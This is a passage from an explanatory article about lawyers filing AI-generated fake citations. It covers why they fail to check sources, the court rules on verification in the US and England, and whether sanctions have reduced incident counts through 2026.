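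Reliance on other people is better documented. LoDuca trusted a colleague he had worked with for more than 25 years, and Al-Haroun's solicitor trusted his client. A second person is a safeguard only if they check the sources, and their signature can give the impression that they did even if they didn't.

Under the cost-benefit rule, a lawyer who considers only the likely fine may also have little reason to check. Suppose 2% of AI-assisted filings contain a fake citation, courts catch half of these, and each one caught costs the lawyer $3,000, the median amount in Vaquill's analysis of cases that involved money. The expected cost is $30 per filing. Looking up ten citations might take 20 minutes, which costs more than $30 if the lawyer's time is worth over $90 an hour. The 2% and the half are guesses, and the calculation leaves out the client's interests, the lawyer's reputation and the risk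 of suspension. Checking is probably worthwhile once those are included, but a lawyer who has never been caught may not think about them.

A study of service workers, cited in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), gives this explanation some support. The main reason for not checking AI output was that nobody was paying attention to the errors. Lawyers have less excuse for not checking, because their opponents usually pay attention to errors.

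### What courts require, and whether it works

Lawyers' duty to check what they file is older than chatbots. In American federal courts, Rule 11 requires a lawyer to make a reasonable inquiry before filing, and a lawyer who keeps defending a claim after learning that it has no merit can also break the rule. In England, Sharp's judgment requires lawyers who use AI for research, or rely on someone else's AI research, to check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' collection of judgments. Heads of firms and barristers' chambers must take practical steps to make sure their lawyers comply. A public reprimand alone will rarely be enough punishment.

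The UNC Law Library mentions a 2026 US state rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". According to Vaquill, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit considered but rejected a general certification rule for AI. The Ninth Circuit suspended two lawyers from practice before it for six months and required their firm to certify its filings for two years. Both appeals courts indicated that lawyers might have received lighter penalties if they had admitted their errors sooner.

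Early punishments didn't stop the problem from growing. When the Mata case made the news, the programmer Simon Willison hoped the publicity would "inoculate" other lawyers, as he recalled in his 2025 post on *AI Hallucination Cases*. An analysis on Social Science Space found steep growth in incidents from May 2023 to mid-December 2025. Without knowing how many filings used AI, we can't conclude from this growth that penalties had no effect, because incidents might have increased more without them.

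The count began to fall in 2026. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, then 117 by the time of Robert's article, about seven weeks into the fourth. He mainly credits better AI models and tools. If he is right, lawyers may be receiving fewer fake citations but checking no more than before, so their overreliance may not have fallen.

Some errors may also have become harder to notice. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit's observation that the problem is now often false quotes or false statements of law. A fall in recorded cases could therefore be partly due to a shift from errors that a quick lookup exposes to errors that require reading the decision.

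The barrister Matthew Lee had counted 76 confirmed or suspected UK cases by September 3 (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, 2026) and 100 by October 28, more than a year after the Ayinde judgment (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026). Better searching or more AI use could explain some of this increase.

A more informative test would take a random sample of filings from courts with and without a certification rule and check every citation in them. This would count errors nobody had noticed and give a failure rate for each group. Researchers could also compare filings before and after the rule in courts that introduced it at different times, while accounting for improvements in the AI tools.
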